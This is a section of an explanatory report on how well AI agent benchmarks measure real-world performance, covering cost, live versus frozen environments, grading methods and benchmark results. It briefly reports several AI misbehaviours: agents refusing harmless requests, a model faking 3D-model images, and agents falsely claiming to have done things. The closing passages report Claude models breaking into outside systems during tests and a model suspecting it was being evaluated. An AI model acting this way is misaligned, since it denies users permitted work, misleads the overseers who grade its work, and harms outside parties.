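Models can also rank differently when compared at equal cost instead of equal numbers of attempts. On ShellBench, an average run cost an estimated $1.10 with GPT-6 Astra and $0.19 with GPT-6.1 Sol, so five attempts with Sol cost less than one with Astra. If a user can tell which attempt worked, Sol is probably better value, since it was only 1.1 points behind on a single attempt. The cheaper retries are much less useful if the first attempt changes a real booking.

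The cost of testing also makes it hard to repeat runs of the most expensive agents often enough to measure their reliability. Kapoor and colleagues spent about $40,000 in total and left Claude Opus 4.1 out of one benchmark because they expected it to cost about $20,000 more.

Time limits make scores depend on the speed of the provider and the scaffold, even when the task itself doesn't run in real time. For the same model, the slowest scaffold on ShellBench took 1.5 to 3.3 times as long as the fastest, so under a short deadline the model could pass in one scaffold and fail in another. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their own timings may not reflect normal use, because they ran many agents in parallel and providers limit request rates. A fairer test would report each agent's score at several time limits, so that buyers could look up the limit closest to their own.

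## Do scores carry over to live services and real work?

Repeated runs and a common scaffold make it easier to tell which of two agents is better at a benchmark, but they don't show whether either agent would do well on a live website or in a job. The features that make a test repeatable can even make it a worse predictor of performance in real use.

### Freezing the world or leaving it running

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist, by Zhu and colleagues, recommends freezing the environment when a benchmark is released, so that others can repeat the results, and advises against relying on websites that keep changing. But tests on a frozen copy don't show whether an agent can cope when a real website changes.

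One option is to accept the limitation and test agents on a copy that resets before every run, as WebArena does. *DynSTEER* (2026), which tests a way of reviewing agents during a run, uses only the 509 ToolSandbox tasks that need no outside services. Live services go down, change their data formats and limit how many requests a user can send. Copies can fail too. *DynSTEER* also sampled 100 coding tasks, each with a stored copy of the software it needed, and kept only the 39 whose copy loaded.

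A second answer is to simulate the change, as Gaia2 does with its scheduled events. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) gives an agent a series of related tasks and, just before some of them, changes part of the environment without telling it. Later tasks need both the information that changed and the information that didn't, so an agent can't succeed by trusting everything it has learned. The team fixes the schedule of changes before it tests any model. In *The World Won't Stay Still* (2026), a program adds a capability to a simulated shop, then reorganises the routes to its data, then removes a capability. Fifty such sequences, with four versions each, give 200 shops.

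A simulation contains only the changes its designers thought of. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) suggests adding seeded random network delays and small shifts in page layout. These make the simulation less predictable, but its designers still choose which kinds of change to include.

The third answer is to use the real services. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 144 working websites. These sites change their layouts, show different versions to different visitors and try to block automated visitors, so nobody can repeat a run exactly. The team stores a video of each run, the agent's messages and the network traffic so that others can at least check the verdict. *RMSWeb* (2026) tests all its models in the same period and moves expired travel dates into the future. This makes comparisons between those models fairer, but their scores may still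 not be comparable with scores from six months earlier.

| | Resettable copy | Scheduled change | Live services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | WebArena | Gaia2 | ClawBench |
| Changes the agent can meet | Only those it causes | Those the designers planned | Any that happen |
| Same test for every agent | Yes | Nearly | No |
| Main weakness | Becomes outdated | Leaves out unforeseen changes | Hard to repeat, and can affect real people |

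### Grading an answer that changes by the day

Live services also make it hard to write an answer key. One of the easiest tasks in *LiveMCP-101* (Yin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) asks for a file listing the five most recently opened unresolved issues in the public code repository of Kubernetes, a program for managing software, and the right list can change within minutes. The benchmark therefore stores a method for finding the answer instead of the answer itself. It has 101 tasks, which agents carry out through 260 tools on 41 MCP servers.

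Each task comes with a plan that names the tools, their arguments and the code for extracting the result. For the Kubernetes task, the plan has two steps: fetch the five newest open issues, then write them to a file. Grading works like this:

1. A reference agent, GPT-4.1, starts following the plan.
2. At the same time, the agent being tested receives the request without the plan and works out its own approach. It has up to 30 rounds, and its tools include many that it doesn't need.
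3. A judge model, also GPT-4.1, compares the two results and gives the tested agent a mark from 1 to 5. Only a 5 counts as success.

The table gives success rates in per cent for four of the models in the August 2025 study. All have since been overtaken.

| Model | All tasks | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 58.42 | 86.67 | 56.67 | 39.02 |
| o3 | 46.53 | 66.67 | 46.67 | 31.71 |
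| Claude Opus 4.1 (extended thinking) | 41.58 | 56.67 | 43.33 | 29.27 |
| Qwen3-235B | 22.77 | 43.33 | 26.67 | 4.88 |

There are only 41 hard tasks, so GPT-5's lead over o3 on these comes from three tasks.

Yin and colleagues also varied the limit on rounds. Agents kept improving as the limit rose from 15 rounds to about 25, even though the longest reference plan has 15 calls and the average is 5.4. The agents used the extra rounds to recover from errors or repeat work. The leading models' most common fault was a well-formed tool call with the wrong content, such as a search for the wrong thing.

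The reference agent and the tested agent can read different data even if they start at the same time. If the reference agent fetches a list of issues at 10:00 and the tested agent fetches it at 10:02, an issue opened in between will make the lists differ, even though both were correct when fetched. Running the reference plan again at the end and accepting either result would reduce this problem.

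The reference can also be wrong. Experts spent about 120 hours revising the plans, and the team validated each task in at least three runs, but a tool can fail or change after that. MCP servers change quickly, as MCPEvol-Bench found, so somebody has to keep repairing the plans.

The judge seems to be a smaller problem. Yin and colleagues had experts mark answers from six models on 30 of the tasks. The experts' agreement with the judge on the results was above 0.85, measured with a form of Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. This form of kappa treats a 4 and a 5 as almost the same mark, although here a 4 is a failure and a 5 is a success. Still, GPT-5's failed answers averaged about 2.4 out of 5, so most of them weren't borderline.

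The method's main limitation for studying planning is that it doesn't make anything change during a run. Running the reference alongside the agent only keeps the answer key current from one test to the next, so an agent can pass the Kubernetes task without ever revising its plan.

### Why early scores on live websites were too high

In early 2025, several companies reported success rates near 90% on WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites. That April, Xue and colleagues published Online-Mind2Web, the 300 tasks for which they built the judge model described earlier. For the main results, at least two people graded each run instead of the model, and a third settled disagreements. OpenAI's Operator succeeded in 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 in 56.3%. The other four agents scored between 28% and 31%.

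The drop in scores from WebVoyager to Online-Mind2Web came largely from differences in the tasks and the graders. It can't come from moving out of a frozen environment, because both benchmarks use live websites. Xue and colleagues built a simple agent that made one Google search and opened a result. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but 22% of a sample from Online-Mind2Web. WebVoyager's judge model also tended to accept agents' false statements about what they had done.

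Live tasks also expire. When Xue and colleagues checked 650 of the original Mind2Web tasks from 2023, 47% were impossible or had an outdated solution.

*Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) fixes several problems in WebVoyager. More than 75 of the original tasks contained fixed dates that would pass. Researchers replaced these with dates of their own choosing, which can change a task's difficulty because an agent may have to click through a calendar month by month to reach a distant date. The new version always sets the date a fixed number of days ahead. It also names the website the agent must use and replaces questions that a model could answer from memory.

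Operator succeeded 68.6% of the time on the repaired tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI reported on the original tasks. Its success rate was 100% on Apple's website and 35% on Booking.com. Some of the drop must come from the harder tasks and stricter rules, so the drop doesn't show that the original runs were graded wrongly. Most of the team work for Emergence AI, which makes a competing web agent.

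### Newer results on live websites

Agents have improved a great deal since then. OpenAI reports a success rate of 92.8% on Online-Mind2Web for GPT-5.4, a model from early 2026. By April 2026, the highest score in Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* table was 97.0%, for an agent from the company Browser Use.

It is hard to say how far apart the leading agents are because their makers used different judges. In the same table, Navigator scores 78.7% with human graders and 64.7% with the judge model that Xue and colleagues built, while Claude 4.5 scores lower with human graders (55.0%) than with the judge model (59.3%). The benchmark's maintainers, the OSU NLP Group, keep separate leaderboards for human and automatic grading. Princeton HAL's leaderboard could have offered a common comparison, but according to its *Online Mind2Web* page, it has stopped adding new models.

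Results are much less favourable on ClawBench, published by Zhang and colleagues in April 2026. Its 153 tasks require the agent to submit something, such as an order, a reservation or a job application. A person first completes each task and identifies the request that would make the submission final. When an agent sends that request, a browser extension saves its contents and blocks it, which prevents real orders. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judges the agent's run by comparing it with the person's.

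| Model | Success (%) | Average tool calls per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3 | – |
| Qwen 3.5 | 26.1 | 42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5 | 13 |

GPT-5.4 scored 92.8% on one set of live tasks and 6.5% on another, ClawBench. The tasks, scaffolds and judges all differ, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of any one of them. The choice of judge can't account for much of it, since human reviewers scored the same ClawBench runs at 8.5%. A more likely cause is that the agent gave up early. It ended 85 of its 153 runs itself and made far fewer tool calls than Qwen 3.5.

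Many of the other failures weren't obviously due to poor planning either. Some websites blocked the agents as bots, and some agents refused harmless requests. Six of the eight models often reached the final confirmation but didn't submit it. An agent that reaches the "Place order" button has carried out nearly the whole plan, and some users would want it to stop there and ask.

Agents often submit requests with the wrong contents. On a second set of 130 tasks, TIGER-Lab's *ClawBench* leaderboard shows that one agent reached the right final request in 48.46% of tasks but had the right contents in only 18.46%. A grader that checked only whether the agent reached that request would have scored it more than twice as high.

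Blocking the last request makes these tests safe, but it also removes the feedback from that step. The agent never learns that its card was declined or that someone else took the table, so the test can't show how it would replan. Planning ahead matters most in tasks with several irreversible steps in a row, such as booking a non-refundable flight and then a hotel, but Zhang and colleagues also had to leave these out.

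### Do scores predict useful work?

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can do jobs that clients have paid people to do. It contains 240 freelance projects, including animations, architectural drawings and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours. The agent receives the client's brief and files and must deliver finished work. Three people compare that work with the professional's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

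In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page gives that model 41.3% in November 2026.

Some of this rise may come from better scaffolds. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a round of tests in which Claude Fable 5 reached 16.1%. A second agent opened the finished files, checked them against the brief and sent them back for correction until it approved them or the budget ran out. The budget per project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models. The report also says that the organisers tried AI judges, which overrated GPT-5.5 by almost three times. In one project, GPT-5.5 had faked images of a 3D model, which a judge could discover only by opening the 3D model.

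The index measures finished freelance projects, not planning alone. Among the agents' deliverables in 2025, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files. An agent with a perfect plan can still fail because it draws badly. The projects are real work, but their briefs never change. Mazeika and colleagues excluded work that requires contact with a client or a team, so the index doesn't test whether an agent would replan when a client changes their mind.

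Anthropic's page allows a rough check of whether other benchmarks predict the index. The table compares the index with OSWorld 2.1, a test of computer use, and AutomationBench, a test of business workflows. All figures are percentages.

| Model | OSWorld 2.1 | AutomationBench | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.3 | 51.4 | 41.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 87.2 | 42.5 | 21.3 |
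| GPT-6 Astra | 79.5 | 41.4 | 20.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.5 | 31.4 | 17.9 |

The four models rank in the same order on AutomationBench as on the index, and only the last two switch places on OSWorld. But the sizes of the gaps differ. Fable 5.2 is 2 points ahead of Opus 5.5 on OSWorld but completes nearly twice as many freelance projects. On ShellBench, the comparison of scaffolds described earlier, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra were less than a point apart on average. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results suggest that a benchmark may help rank models without showing how much more work the better one can do.

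Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, averaging 65% of the available points. The same two models completed about a fifth of the Remote Labor Index projects. Both the work and the scoring differ between the two tests. Epoch gives partial credit, while the index requires a complete, acceptable product.

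In November 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two with the highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI capability. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. The evidence comes from one small organisation, but it shows that a model can get top benchmark scores and still fall short of what an employer wants.

None of these studies compares an agent's benchmark score with the same agent's results in service. The closest evidence comes from a customer quoted on OpenAI's page for GPT-5.4, who reported that the model succeeded on the first attempt 95% of the time in tests on about 30,000 property tax and homeowners' association websites. The same model scored 6.5% on ClawBench, so a low score on a broad benchmark doesn't rule out good results on one narrow, repetitive job.

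A proper comparison would test the same model and scaffold on the benchmark and in the live service, take a random sample of real requests, and check later what had happened to each order or booking. It would also have to include several agents, to show whether those with higher scores served customers better. Without such a comparison, a company can't tell how many more of its customers' problems an agent would solve if its τ-bench score rose by 10 points.

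### When a test is too real, or not real enough

A realistic test can do real damage. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Telling an agent that its actions have no real consequences is therefore a poor safeguard. Blocking the dangerous request, as ClawBench does, is better because it works whatever the agent believes.

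The opposite risk is that a model suspects it is being tested and behaves differently. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested in 96% of cases in one alignment evaluation. An agent that is more careful when it suspects a test will look more reliable than it is, while one that thinks a booking is imaginary may skip checks it would make for a real customer. The evaluation tested safety, not planning, so it doesn't show how much suspicion affects planning scores. Researchers could measure this by running the same tasks with and without obvious signs of a test, such as made-up company names.
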